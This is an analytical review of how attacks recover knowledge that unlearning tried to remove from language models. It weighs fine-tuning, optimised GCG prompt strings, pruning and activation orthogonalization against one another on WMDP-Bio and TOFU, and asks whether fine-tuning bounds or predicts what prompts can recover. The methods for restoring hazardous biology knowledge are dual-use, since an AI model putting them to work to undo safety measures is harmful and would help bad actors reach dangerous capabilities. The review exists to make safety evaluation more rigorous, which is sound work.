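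*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) calls the shortfall "obscurity" and defines it as the true worst-case error minus the error a particular attack finds. For an unlearned model and a suite S, the equivalent is R*(A, M) − R*(S, M). Nobody can compute this, but a stronger attack gives a lower bound on it. If the suite recovered 31 points and a new attack recovers 45, the obscurity was at least 14 points.

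### What a proven bound requires

In this field, true upper bounds come from proofs. As Uesato and colleagues explain, the usual approach for image classifiers is to replace the attacker's problem with a relaxed one that a computer can solve exactly. The relaxed problem allows everything the attacker could do and some things the attacker couldn't, so its maximum is at least as high as the true one. The difficulty is keeping it close enough to the true maximum to be useful.

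*Crossing the Margin Cliff* (2026) proves a bound for fine-tuning attacks on unlearned language models. It uses a margin, Δ, which is negative when the model disfavours the forgotten answers and rises as an attack brings them back. With the terms regrouped, the bound is

Δ(after) ≤ Δ(before) + n(ηGH + ½Lη²H²) + c

Here n is the number of training steps, η is the learning rate, and ηH is the largest distance one step may move the weights. G limits how steeply the margin can rise as the weights move, L limits how quickly that steepness can change, and c is a constant. The bound holds for every attack within these limits, whatever text the attacker trains on.

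Suppose the margin starts at −4, each step can add at most 0.1, and c is negligible. After 16 steps the margin is at most −2.4, so no attacker in this class can have raised it to zero. After 50 steps the limit is +1, and the bound no longer rules out recovery. The theorem doesn't cover an attacker who takes more or larger steps than it assumes, or who moves the weights into a region where G and L are larger. The same formula covers LoRA and full fine-tuning, but each needs its own value of H, and the only way to find out which takes larger steps is to measure them. In the paper's runs, full fine-tuning was the strongest attack.

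The suites in use have no such theorem behind them. Their case rests on experiments, the argument from access, and an analogy with engineering.

### Testing beyond the expected load

Che and colleagues compare tampering attacks to structural tests, which follow fixed rules. In aviation, the Code of Federal Regulations (2010) sets a safety factor of 1.5 for large aeroplanes, which means the structure must support 1.5 times its limit load (the heaviest load expected in service) for at least three seconds without failing.

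*Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) lists five things that safety factors should cover: heavier loads than foreseen, worse materials, faulty theory, unknown ways of failing, and human error. Nobody can put a reliable probability on an unknown way of failing, so engineers leave a margin. An evaluator who worries about prompts that nobody has thought of has a similar reason to leave one.

But a safety factor needs a scale on which more is worse. If a beam holds 150 tonnes, it should hold 100 tonnes of the same kind of load. Toxicologists make a similar assumption when they find a dose that does animals no visible harm and divide it by a safety factor to get a dose for humans. Clausen and Cantwell (2007), in *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules*, point out that this requires a smaller dose never to be more dangerous than a larger one, an assumption some toxicologists dispute. Attacks have no obvious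 scale. There is no clear way to say how many times stronger fine-tuning is than a prompt, and more fine-tuning isn't always a stronger attack, since too high a learning rate can wreck the model.

Hansson also notes that a safety factor typically protects against one kind of failure. A part may need one factor for bending out of shape and another for fatigue, the damage that builds up under repeated loads. A static test doesn't measure resistance to fatigue, however heavy the load. Likewise, a model might withstand training on biology papers and still reveal the unlearned knowledge in response to a prompt that works in some other way.

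Engineers have also had much longer to correct their safety factors, and Clausen and Cantwell describe how some of these changed gradually in response to experience. By contrast, the main evidence that fine-tuning is a conservative test of unlearning comes from versions of a single model. The analogy with safety factors is a good reason to include tampering attacks in a suite, but it doesn't show how much margin they provide.

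### Bounding is not predicting

A tampering attack can recover more than the best prompt on every model and still not show which models are most vulnerable to prompts. Another attack can rank the models perfectly by that vulnerability, even if it always recovers less than the best prompt. The table gives invented recoveries, in percentage points, for four unlearned models.

| Model | Best prompt | Fine-tuning | Pruning |
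|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 40 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 38 | 7 |
| C | 15 | 41 | 12 |
| D | 20 | 39 | 17 |

Fine-tuning recovers at least as much as the best prompt on all four models, but its scores have zero correlation with the best prompt's. It recovers slightly more from model A than from model D, though a prompter could recover four times as much from D as from A. Pruning scores correlate perfectly with the best prompt's but are always three points lower. If the evaluator's limit were 18 points, D would pass the pruning test with 17, even though a prompter could recover 20.

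Adding three points to every pruning result would fix the problem for these four models, but it would work for a fifth only if the gap stayed the same. The fine-tuning bound could also fail on a fifth model, since it has only been shown to hold for four.

An upper bound is easy to get if it doesn't have to be informative. An evaluator could assume that every attack recovers everything, or train the model on the test answers. Both would give a high figure for every model, including one that had forgotten everything.

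Che and colleagues found both patterns in real models. Fine-tuning usually recovered more than the input-space attacks, while the success of pruning, benign fine-tuning and attacks on activations correlated with that of the input-space attacks. In a separate experiment on models trained to refuse harmful requests, they compared tampering with Cascade, a commercial multi-turn attack. The tampering attacks' success correlated with Cascade's but generally did not exceed it. The correlation is weak evidence because it comes from only nine models, but it shows that an attack can help predict another attack's success even when it isn't an upper bound.

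### What each claim would justify

A developer who wants to publish a model's weights needs the claim about future attackers. Resisting today's prompts isn't enough, because nobody can recall a published model when a better attack appears. It matters less whether fine-tuning reveals old knowledge or teaches new knowledge, since an attacker can use either, but it still matters whether the attacker could have taught another public model just as easily.

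OpenAI faced this decision with gpt-oss, a model whose weights it released in 2025. It had filtered hazardous biology out of the training data rather than unlearning it afterwards. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make the model as dangerous as they could. They assumed a skilled attacker with a computing budget in the millions of dollars who could not train a comparable model from scratch. They trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, gave it a web browser, and included the WMDP biology and chemistry questions in its training data. On OpenAI's biology tests, the resulting model scored one point higher than o3, an earlier closed model, on one test and lower on the rest. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded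 that the model had not reached OpenAI's "High" threshold for biological, chemical or cyber risk.

Wallace and colleagues' result is a lower bound on what such an attacker could do, because it is the best that one team achieved, although they write of the "worst case" and the "ceiling". They tried to strengthen the attack, but supervised fine-tuning and extra software tools added little in cybersecurity, and taking a majority vote among many answers did not help in biology. This makes the estimate fairly persuasive for attackers in 2025, but less so for later ones, because new methods can change results a lot. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type, and then 71% on the first attempt when other researchers gave it better tools.

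A company that tells someone it has erased their data needs the attack's recovery to be an upper bound on what the model still knows. If it were, low recovery would mean that little remains in the weights, but high recovery would not prove that the company had failed, because the attack might have taught the model the answers.

The comparison with prompts matters most for a model that users can reach only through an interface. If fine-tuning recovered at least as much as every possible prompt, and it recovered only 3 points, the provider could infer that no user would recover more than 3 points by prompting. This requires the provider to keep the weights secret and not to offer fine-tuning as a service. Barnett and Thiergart likewise argue that, in evaluations generally, testers who can fine-tune have an advantage over attackers until the weights leak.

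High recovery is much less informative for such a provider. If fine-tuning recovers about 40 points, as in all four invented models, the best prompt might recover 5 or 20. The provider can withhold the model to be safe, or estimate how much the best prompt would recover by using attacks that predict the success of prompts.

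## Do fine-tuning attacks recover at least as much as other attacks?

In the largest direct comparison, Che and colleagues attacked 65 models, and on 64 of them brief fine-tuning raised the WMDP-Bio score at least as much as the best of five prompt attacks.

### Sixty-five versions of one model

Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saved eight checkpoints from each run, choosing settings that made the unlearning progress gradually across them. That makes 64 models, so the 65th model is presumably the original.

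The unlearning methods differ in what they train the model to do. GradDiff raises the model's error on the forget set and lowers it on the retain set. ELM trains the model to imitate someone who doesn't know the subject, and TAR trains it against simulated fine-tuning attacks. The other five methods interfere with activations. RMU pushes them in a random direction, and a variant of RMU adds training against perturbations. RepNoise makes activations on harmful text resemble random noise. Representation rerouting turns activations at right angles to their original direction, and PB&J projects away the parts that the forget set depends on most.

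Each model also had an unlearning score, which is high when the model has lost the biology knowledge and kept its general abilities. Che and colleagues weighted the models by this score when calculating correlations, but the count of 64 out of 65 is unweighted.

### What the attacks recovered

Representation rerouting gives a clear example. The original Llama scored 70% on WMDP-Bio and the unlearned version scored 26%, about what blind guessing would give. The best prompt attack raised this to 28%, and the best tampering attack raised it to 66%. As shares of what unlearning had removed, these are

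best prompt: (28 − 26) / (70 − 26) = 2/44 ≈ 5%

best tampering attack: (66 − 26) / (70 − 26) = 40/44 ≈ 91%

The prompt's two-point gain could be chance. An evaluator who used only prompts would have reported that the model had forgotten almost all of the targeted knowledge, even though a short attack could return it nearly to its original score.

The example also illustrates how loose a bound can be: tampering recovered 40 points, and the best prompt two.

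Fine-tuning raised scores by more than 30 points for every method that had preserved the model's general abilities. The shortest attack, a single training step on 64 texts, added more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, even though the texts came from the retain set, which contains biology papers without hazardous content. TAR was the only method that largely resisted fine-tuning, and just one of the nine fine-tuning settings raised its score by more than 10 points. But TAR had damaged the model's general abilities so much that Che and colleagues call this robustness unremarkable.

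The count of 64 uses the better result from LoRA or full fine-tuning for each model. The two methods did not work equally well on the same models, so a suite with only one of them might match or exceed fewer prompt attacks.

### An attack the designers had not seen

Some of the paper's authors were affiliated with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. They contributed an unpublished attack from the institute, which the other authors had no access to. The attack works on the model's input, and the team ran it with the same data and procedure as the five public attacks.

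Fine-tuning matched or beat the private attack on 60 of the 65 models. This one unfamiliar attack beat fine-tuning on five models, while the five familiar attacks together had beaten it on only one. Sixty is still a high count, and it is the paper's best evidence about attacks that a suite's designers haven't thought of, but it comes from a single attack. The drop from 64 to 60 suggests that the count for known prompts somewhat overstates how well fine-tuning compares with other attacks.

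### Different attacks for bounding and predicting

LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology papers gave the bound, but the weaker tampering attacks (the two perturbations, pruning, and benign fine-tuning) correlated better with the success of prompts. All these correlations weakened with the private attack, and those for pruning and benign fine-tuning held up best.

A plausible reason is that the weaker tampering attacks have abilities closer to those of prompts. Small perturbations of the embeddings succeed when the knowledge is only lightly suppressed, and prompts probably need that too. Training on biology papers works on both lightly and heavily suppressed knowledge, so its results are less useful for distinguishing them. When Che and colleagues grouped the attacks by how similarly they succeeded across models, pruning and benign fine-tuning were grouped with gradient-free prompt attacks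 such as BEAST and PAIR. LoRA and full fine-tuning were less alike than input-space and latent-space attacks were.

They also asked how many separate kinds of vulnerability the eleven attacks measured. Each model has eleven results, one per attack. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of these results that varies most from model to model, then the combination that accounts for most of the remaining variation, and so on. If all eleven results rose and fell together, one combination would account for all the variation. If they were unrelated and equally variable, each combination would account for 1/11 of the variation, and any three for about 27%.

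Three principal components accounted for 89% of the variance in results across the eleven attacks, which Che and colleagues interpret as evidence that the attacks exploit related mechanisms. The first component separates the two adversarial fine-tuning attacks from the other nine. This fits the finding that fine-tuning attacks recover at least as much as prompt attacks but don't closely predict how much prompt attacks recover.

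There are three reasons not to read too much into the 89%. First, each run's eight checkpoints lie along a single path from slight to thorough unlearning, and eight such paths can't vary in very many ways. Second, Che and colleagues describe centring the results but not rescaling them, so the attacks whose results vary most, such as fine-tuning, would have the most influence on the components. Third, a single exception is enough to break an upper bound. If one model out of 65 resisted fine-tuning but not a prompt-based attack, it would add little to the total variation, and three components could describe the rest very well while missing it.

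The prompt attacks resemble each other even more closely. Their correlations range from 0.78 to 0.97, so any two share between 61% and 94% of their variation (the square of the correlation). GCG and AutoPrompt, the two most effective prompt attacks, had a correlation of 0.88. Because the five attacks overlap this much, beating all of them is easier than beating five unrelated attacks.

### How much tampering adds to a prediction

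If tampering results provide information that prompt attacks don't, adding them to the results of some prompt attacks should help an evaluator predict the highest success rate any such attack will reach. Che and colleagues tested this with linear regression. They counted the private attack as a sixth input-space attack and tried to predict, for each model, the highest success rate among the six. To simulate evaluating a model unlearned by an unfamiliar method, they fitted the regression on seven methods, tested it on the eighth, and repeated this for each method in turn.

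R² measures how well the predictions fit, with 1 meaning perfect predictions and 0 meaning predictions no better than always guessing the average. With three predictors, the best combination of prompt attacks alone reached 0.77. Allowing tampering attacks among the predictors raised this to 0.82. When the target was the average prompt attack instead of the worst, tampering attacks did not consistently improve the predictions.

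The gain of 0.05 is modest. Che and colleagues argue that the experiment understates the value of tampering, because the prompt attacks they used as predictors were so similar to the ones they were predicting. Their argument is reasonable, but it concerns attacks that nobody has tested.

They also point out that the five trios of attacks with the smallest prediction errors each include at least one tampering attack, but five trios picked at random would all include one about 60% of the time. Of the 220 possible trios drawn from six input-space and six tampering attacks, 200 include a tampering attack.

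The division between bounding and predicting is not absolute, since LoRA fine-tuning appears in three of the five listed trios, though full fine-tuning appears in none. A result that correlates only loosely with prompt success can still improve a prediction if it corrects the other predictors' errors.

The errors are large enough to matter in practice. The paper prints the smallest as 0.0453%, but an error that small is inconsistent with an R² of about 0.6, so the figure is almost certainly a fraction of 1, or about 4.5 percentage points. The best prompt recovered two points on the model unlearned by representation rerouting, so a typical prediction for that model could be off by twice the quantity it was predicting.

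Tampering attacks on WMDP-Bio also did poorly at predicting performance on a different test. The UK AI Security Institute has its own test of biology knowledge that could be misused. Models' scores on it had a correlation of 0.64 with their WMDP-Bio scores, so some models did better on it than their WMDP-Bio scores would suggest. Che and colleagues checked whether tampering attacks on WMDP-Bio could identify those models. The relationship was weak for most of the attacks, though pruning and benign fine-tuning did somewhat better. They conclude that tampering can be informative about new attacks on the same task without being informative about a new task. For a developer who has tested only WMDP-Bio, adding more attacks therefore gives limited information about a model's knowledge of dangerous biology in general.

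### How strong is 64 out of 65?

If we treat the 65 models as independent draws from all the unlearned models that might exist, one failure in 65 is a rate of 1.5%, with a 95% confidence interval that extends up to about 8%. For the private attack, five failures in 65 is 7.7%, with an interval from about 3% to 17%. Even on this generous assumption, the data are compatible with a prompt like the institute's recovering more than fine-tuning on one model in six.

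That assumption is too generous, though. Two neighbouring checkpoints from the same run are nearly the same model, so if fine-tuning beats the prompts on one, it will probably do so on the other. Che and colleagues acknowledge that the points are not independent and use their p-values only as a rough guide. There may be closer to eight independent observations, one for each method. If fine-tuning had won on all eight methods, the same kind of interval would still include a loss rate of up to 37% on new methods. The methods are hardly independent either, since five of the eight work by interfering with activations. All eight were applied to the same model, which has eight billion parameters, and Che and colleagues name this as a limitation.

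Wins at the earliest checkpoints are weak evidence. These checkpoints had undergone little unlearning, so attacks had little to recover, and a difference of a point or two between the best prompt and the best fine-tuning run could easily be chance. The late checkpoints are more informative because the model had lost many points by then, so the attacks could differ widely.

The comparison also depends on how good the prompt attacks were. Including five prompt attacks and only two fine-tuning attacks favoured the prompts, but averaging the gradient-guided searches favoured fine-tuning. Che and colleagues ran each of these searches several ways, including reusing strings found on other models, and report its mean performance unless they specify otherwise. Suppose three GCG runs recover 4, 6 and 14 points from a model and fine-tuning recovers 12. Fine-tuning beats the mean of 8, but an attacker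 would use the string that recovered 14. A test of whether fine-tuning gives an upper bound should therefore compare it with the best run.

The suite's designers also did not tailor the searches to the methods they were attacking. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) describes the attacks in an early version of this work as "off-the-shelf" and contrasts them with its own, which were adapted to the defence. Standard GCG had failed against RMU, which fills the model's activations with noise as soon as it detects hazardous text. Łucki and colleagues instead searched for a string to place before the question that would keep the model from detecting the topic, and they changed the search's objective to compare activations inside the model. On Zephyr-7B, a different model from the one in the 65-model experiment, the adapted attack raised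 the RMU version's score from 29.9% to 53.9%, recovering about 70% of what unlearning had removed. Stronger prompt attacks on the 65 models might have closed some of the gap with fine-tuning, though the gap was often wide.

The multiple-choice format could also distort the comparison. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models, which had seen little hazardous biology in training, by perturbing their activations. The attack was surprisingly effective on multiple-choice questions but failed when the model had to rate each answer separately without seeing the others. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that the perturbation had found general tricks for multiple-choice tests. An attack can therefore raise a model's WMDP-Bio score without recovering more knowledge, so an attack that scores higher than another does not necessarily expose more knowledge. The distortion could favor either prompts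 or fine-tuning, since both may improve a model's skill at multiple-choice tests.

### Slips in the published account

Four of the nine fine-tuning settings exceed the limit of 16 steps and 128 examples given in the paper's main text. One of the four goes through 400 examples twice in batches of 16, which would take 50 steps, not the 25 listed. The mismatch may have come from an earlier draft. In a workshop version of the study, *Model Manipulation Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Unlearning*, Che, Casper and colleagues wrote that 50 steps of LoRA were enough to undo unlearning.

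This barely affects the finding that unlearning is easy to reverse, since the attack with one training step already reversed most of it. It matters more to anyone who repeats the comparison between fine-tuning and prompts. If some of the 64 wins came from the longer runs, an evaluator who stops at 16 steps might see fewer.

One sentence also mistakenly describes fine-tuning as a way to "over-estimate" a model's robustness, where it must mean vulnerability. An evaluator who took it literally would think that surviving a fine-tuning attack proves less than it does.

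### The same comparison with refusals

Che and colleagues repeated the experiment on nine publicly available versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this time measuring how often an attack got the model to comply with harmful requests. Most of the nine had extra training to refuse such requests. Fine-tuning matched or beat the best of five prompt attacks on eight of the nine models. The exception was a model that its makers had trained to comply with anything, so it had few refusals for an attack to remove.

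The bound did not hold for the multi-turn attack Cascade, which can adjust its wording as the model responds, while the tampered models received each request only once. It may also have failed partly because the fine-tuning was very light, with at most 64 examples and 16 steps, and a heavier run might have matched Cascade.

How far this applies to unlearning is uncertain. A persistent questioner may persuade a refusing model to answer, since it usually still has the knowledge, but a model whose activations have been scrambled may be unable to give a useful answer however long the conversation lasts. But all the public prompt attacks on the 65 unlearned models used a single turn, so the count of 64 is not evidence about multi-turn attacks.

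Three components explained 96% of the variation across the nine models, even more than in the unlearning experiment. This is unsurprising with so few models, because after centring, nine models can differ in at most eight independent ways, however many attacks are used.

### Results on other models

No later study repeats the whole design on another model. The most extensive search for strong tampering attacks, by Hossain and colleagues, covers 21 models, but it includes no prompt attacks and measures compliance with harmful requests, so it can't show whether fine-tuning recovers at least as much knowledge as other attacks. However, several papers about unlearning methods report results for both fine-tuning and other attacks.

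Most comparisons find that fine-tuning attacks recover at least as much as other attacks. *UnlearningSoup* (2026) tested models derived from Llama-3.2-3B on TOFU and found relearning substantially more aggressive than prompt-based attacks. This extends the pattern to a smaller model and to facts about invented authors, which can't be learned from general biology. On Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, *RepSelect* (2026) found that even an attack adapted to the defence was weaker than ordinary fine-tuning in every case.

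The most useful figures come from two studies of Zephyr-7B. Łucki and colleagues attacked three versions: one unlearned with RMU, one with NPO (which trains the model away from its original answers), and one trained with DPO to refuse questions about the hazardous topics. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) later used much the same attacks on eight versions of their own. They made four by pushing the model's activations on hazardous text along a chosen direction, and four by removing the part of the activations that lay along it. The direction was either random or represented a concept, such as truthfulness, positive sentiment or refusal. They were mainly studying how the direction affects the model's other behaviour, and the attacks were a side experiment in an appendix.

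Both studies include a latent-space attack called orthogonalization. The attacker runs the original and unlearned models on the same text, takes the average difference between their activations at each layer, and treats that as the direction unlearning introduced. The attacker then removes this direction from the unlearned model's activations while it answers questions, without changing its weights.

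The table gives WMDP-Bio accuracy in per cent. The prompt is the improved GCG string, and the fine-tuning uses LoRA on five examples from the forget set. Zephyr-7B scored about 64% before unlearning in both studies.

| Version of Zephyr-7B | No attack | Prompt | Fine-tuning | Orthogonalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU (Łucki and colleagues) | 29.9 | 53.9 | 62.4 | 64.7 |
| NPO (Łucki and colleagues) | 29.5 | 46.0 | 47.4 | 45.1 |
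| DPO refusal training (Łucki and colleagues) | 27.9 | 49.0 | 57.3 | 50.7 |
| Random direction added (Dang and colleagues) | 26.8 | 30.1 | 59.0 | 62.8 |
| Truthfulness added | 29.7 | 33.1 | 25.3 | 62.8 |
| Sentiment added | 26.5 | 26.3 | 29.1 | 63.8 |
| Refusal added | 26.2 | 41.4 | 44.8 | 62.5 |
| Random direction removed | 60.5 | 59.7 | 62.9 | 61.4 |
| Truthfulness removed | 39.8 | 44.4 | 63.8 | 54.4 |
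| Sentiment removed | 38.8 | 42.4 | 58.1 | 50.7 |
| Refusal removed | 48.3 | 39.0 | 61.5 | 60.6 |

Fine-tuning recovered more than the prompt on ten of the eleven models. The prompt was stronger than an ordinary GCG string, and the fine-tuning used only five examples, so this is fairly good support for the pattern in the Llama models. Some of the margins are small. The difference on the NPO model was 1.4 points, about one standard error of a single score, so it is a tie. The model with a random direction removed had barely unlearned anything, so its result means little.

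The one case where fine-tuning recovered less than another attack, on the model with truthfulness added, looks like a failed run. Fine-tuning lowered the biology score from 29.7% to 25.3% and the score on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 54.9% to 47.4%. An evaluator who saw that drop should have changed the settings and tried again. Dang and colleagues varied the number of examples from five to 1,000 and report that small amounts of fine-tuning on hazardous or related text fully recovered the forgotten knowledge. Łucki and colleagues found that more data helped. The NPO model reached 52.7% with ten examples from the retain set, compared with 47.4% with five from the forget set, and 1,000 examples from the retain set fully restored all three models.

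Fine-tuning did much worse in the comparison with orthogonalization. It recovered more on only six of the eleven models, and on the three with a concept added it scored 18 to 38 points lower. The orthogonalized models scored 62% to 64%, almost the same as the original Zephyr. Test-taking tricks are unlikely to explain scores that high, since O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models scored about 40% on the full benchmark. Removing one fixed direction at each layer could hardly supply the answers to more than a thousand questions. The models therefore still had the knowledge, and fine-tuning on five examples had failed to recover most of it.

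An outside attacker would seldom need this version of orthogonalization, because it requires the original model, which they could simply question instead. Developers normally still have the original model after unlearning, so they can use this version to test the unlearned one. Łucki and colleagues also developed a version that doesn't need the original.

Fine-tuning can beat prompts and still miss much of what a model knows. Dang and colleagues showed this when they attacked the same eight models again, training on cybersecurity text and scoring them on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, where the original Zephyr scored 43.3%. Fine-tuning beat the prompt on all eight. But on the three models with a concept added, it reached only 25.9% to 28.1%, barely above guessing, while the prompt reached 24.6% to 26.6%. Orthogonalization brought the same three models to between 40.6% and 41.5%. An evaluator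 who compared only fine-tuning and prompts would have found that the bound held on every model and concluded that three of them had forgotten nearly everything.

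## When does fine-tuning teach the model instead of revealing what it kept?

Fine-tuning can also make an unlearned model look as if it kept more than it did, because a higher score after an attack may come from what the model learned from the attacker's texts. Feng and colleagues argue that this information injection leaves many published attacks on unlearned models inconclusive. They show convincingly that it can happen, but it probably explains little of the recovery in the best-known attacks, and other researchers have found ways to rule it out.

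### Learning about strangers

TOFU makes injection easy to detect because its authors are invented, so a model trained before the benchmark came out could not have learned about them. Feng and colleagues wrote a multiple-choice version with ten questions about each of the 200 authors. They fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a small language model older than TOFU, on 100, 200 or 500 of the questions and tested it on questions about different authors. Accuracy on the held-out questions rose significantly, even though the training should not have helped.

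Phi-1.5 had no memory of these authors to recover, so it must have learned something general. It may have learned to answer with a letter, or that the right options tend to differ from the wrong ones in length or style. It may also have learned patterns in how GPT-4 invents authors, such as which genres it gives to writers from which countries. The experiment doesn't show which of these happened, but any of them could also raise the score of an unlearned model with no knowledge left. An evaluator who trained such a model on the retained authors and then saw its score on the forgotten ones rise would wrongly report that it had recovered knowledge.

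The result depends on no author appearing in both the training and test sets. If some of an author's ten questions were in the training set and others in the test set, the model could have learned facts about that author, and the gain would be less surprising.

O'Brien and colleagues measured how much practice with multiple-choice questions raises scores on WMDP-Bio. They trained two of their models on 98,764 questions from other subjects, about 36 million tokens, after removing any that might teach hazardous biology. On the 868 WMDP-Bio questions that are hardest to guess, the model with filtered training data rose from 33.9% to 35.8%, and the ordinary model from 43.6% to 45.6%. These gains of about two points are small, but both models had already seen a great deal of question-and-answer text, and Phi-1.5 may have had more to gain from the practice.

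Another experiment by O'Brien and colleagues is more worrying for anyone who uses biology papers in an attack. They had a language model rewrite the WMDP-Bio forget set so that its advanced biology was wrong, then trained filtered models on the result. They expected this to suppress the hazardous knowledge further, but scores often went up. False papers can't teach the right answers if the rewriting worked, so they suspect that training on text resembling biology papers made the models better at exploiting clues in the questions. A model's WMDP-Bio score can therefore rise after training on biology papers even if the model has neither recovered nor learned any relevant facts.

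### Room for the answers

Feng and colleagues make a similar objection to prompts that a program has optimised. Their example is the improved GCG string that Łucki and colleagues put in front of each question, which raised the RMU version of Zephyr-7B to 53.9%. They compare the information needed to answer that many questions with the information that the string can hold. Choosing one of four options takes two bits, and choosing one token from a vocabulary of 32,000 takes about 15:

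answers: 1,300 questions × 2 bits × 0.55 = 1,430 bits

string: 100 tokens × log₂ 32,000 ≈ 1,500 bits

The string therefore has enough room for the answers. It would need fewer than 1,430 bits, because the model can guess some answers. If the string supplied answers to 40% of the questions and the model guessed the rest, the model would get 40% + (60% × 25%) = 55% right, and the string would need only 1,040 bits.

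But the count is only an upper limit on what a string of this length could hold. Łucki and colleagues' search used six WMDP questions, whose answers amount to 12 bits. The search also compared the unlearned model's activations with the original model's, which could supply more than 12 bits, but only about those six questions. It did not use the other 1,267 questions, so it could not have put their answers into the string, though it could have found a general trick for multiple-choice tests.

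Feng and colleagues' next experiment suggests that such tricks can raise scores a lot. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct on the WMDP-Bio test questions until it had memorised them, then used seven of the questions to optimise a string on that model. When they put the string in front of the questions for the original Llama, without this fine-tuning, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. That is about 177 more correct answers, far more than seven questions could supply. The string may have taught the model to exploit clues, or helped it use biology it already knew. The original Llama had not been through unlearning, so a prompt that adds 14 points to an unlearned model's score doesn't prove that unlearning had hidden knowledge. Łucki and colleagues' string added 24 points, and a natural check would be to try it on a model that never had the knowledge.

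The answer format also affects the score. With the same GCG string, Zephyr's 53.9% fell to 26.3% when Feng and colleagues scored its written answers to open-ended questions instead of the letter it rated most probable. They suggest that the string mostly improves multiple-choice performance. The better evidence for this is that the string hardly improved the unlearned model's open-ended score. The 28-point drop is weak evidence by itself, because intact models also do much worse when they can't see the options. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy was 72.4% on the ordinary test, but 46.3% when O'Brien and colleagues had it rate each answer separately.

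Fine-tuning attacks show a similar pattern. In Feng and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning returned unlearned models to about their original accuracy when they chose a letter, but not when they had to rate the full text of each answer. The shortfall was largest for models unlearned with NPO.

One of their results can't reflect retained knowledge. For each of 100 questions, they looked for the shortest added string that would make a model answer correctly, and counted the attack as a success if the string was short enough. When the model had to write out the answer, the attack tended to succeed more often on the NPO version of Zephyr than on the original. Unlearning can't have added hazardous knowledge, so the success rate must also depend on something else, such as how easily a string can steer the model's output.

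### Four hundred answers from ten texts

The most striking result open to this criticism is Łucki and colleagues' fine-tuning attack on the RMU model. Fine-tuning on five texts raised the model's score from 29.9% to 62.4%, close to the original model's 64.4%. Feng and colleagues describe the five texts as coming from the retain set, but Łucki and colleagues took them from the forget set. The difference matters because the forget set includes papers that the question writers used, while the retain set consists of general biology papers chosen to avoid both the forget set and the topics of the questions. Fine-tuning on ten texts from the retain set raised the score to 61.6%, which is harder to explain as teaching.

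A rise from 29.9% to 61.6% means about 400 more correct answers. Some of these may only reflect a restored ability to guess. But about 275 remain even if we count only the gain above 40%, which is roughly what O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models score. Ten general biology texts can't contain 275 facts about subjects that their selection was meant to exclude. The five texts from the forget set are also unlikely to have supplied the answers. That set has 24,453 papers, so if each question depended on one of them, five papers picked at random would probably not cover even one question.

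The score also rose when Łucki and colleagues attacked the model without training it. Orthogonalization, which changes only the activations, brought the score to 64.7%. Another attack deleted weights that mattered for text from the forget set but not for general knowledge. Deleting 0.9% of the RMU model's weights this way raised its score to 54.0%. The choice of weights carries a little information about the forget set, but deleting them is unlikely to teach the model virology.

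The version of Zephyr trained to refuse questions on the hazardous topics is a useful comparison, because nobody claims that refusal training erases knowledge. Fine-tuning on the same ten texts from the retain set raised its score from 27.9% to 57.0%. The RMU model, which was trained to unlearn the material, recovered even more. Neither model lost more than two points of general knowledge, so the attack had changed them only slightly.

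Feng and colleagues' own data also suggest that fine-tuning reverses the unlearning instead of teaching the answers. They took one model unlearned with multiple-choice questions and another unlearned with full papers, and retrained each on retained material in both formats. Recovery tended to need fewer examples when the format matched the one used for unlearning. If fine-tuning taught facts, its effect should depend on which facts the text contains, and there is no obvious reason it should depend on the format used for unlearning. The match would matter if unlearning had trained the model to respond badly to text in a certain format, and more training on that format undid that effect.

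Retained knowledge is therefore a much better explanation for the return to about 62%. Injection and test-taking tricks can't plausibly account for most of the rise. They may account for some of it, though, so we can't conclude from the two scores that the model had kept exactly 94% or 97% of what it knew.

### Facts that the training text leaves out

Łucki and colleagues' result is persuasive partly because the attack was so small. An evaluator who wants to train the model for longer needs another way to avoid teaching it the answers. Deeb and Roger collect facts that don't help in guessing one another, have the model unlearn all of them, then retrain it on some and test it on the rest. For example, knowing that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 doesn't reveal when Pac-Man came out, so if retraining on the first fact brings back the second, the second was still in the weights.

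Each of their datasets has five groups of 157 facts. The attack trains on four groups (628 facts) and tests on the fifth. The datasets cover the years of twentieth-century events, general knowledge from MMLU, hazardous knowledge from WMDP, and randomly generated birth years for randomly generated names. The model, usually Llama 3 8B, unlearns the facts as ordinary sentences but is retrained and tested on multiple-choice questions. For MMLU, they put each subject area entirely in the training groups or entirely in the test group. For WMDP, they removed questions that were similar to one another or that tested a skill, which cut 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions to 785.

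Because the birth years were invented, Deeb and Roger could give the same retraining to a model that had never seen any of them. Its best score on the held-out people was 31.2%, compared with 25% for blind guessing. They tried six learning rates and six training lengths and kept the best result, so luck could account for most of the difference. The retraining taught the model almost nothing about the people it left out.

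They also checked that the attack could find knowledge they knew was there. They taught a model the birth years by training only the first half of its layers, until it got 98% right. They then froze those layers and trained only the second half to unlearn some of the birth years. Accuracy on those fell to 35%, although the layers that had learned them were unchanged. The model still got 82% right on other birth years of the same kind, so the training had suppressed particular people's birth years and not birth years in general. Retraining on some of the suppressed birth years quickly brought accuracy on the others to 83%.

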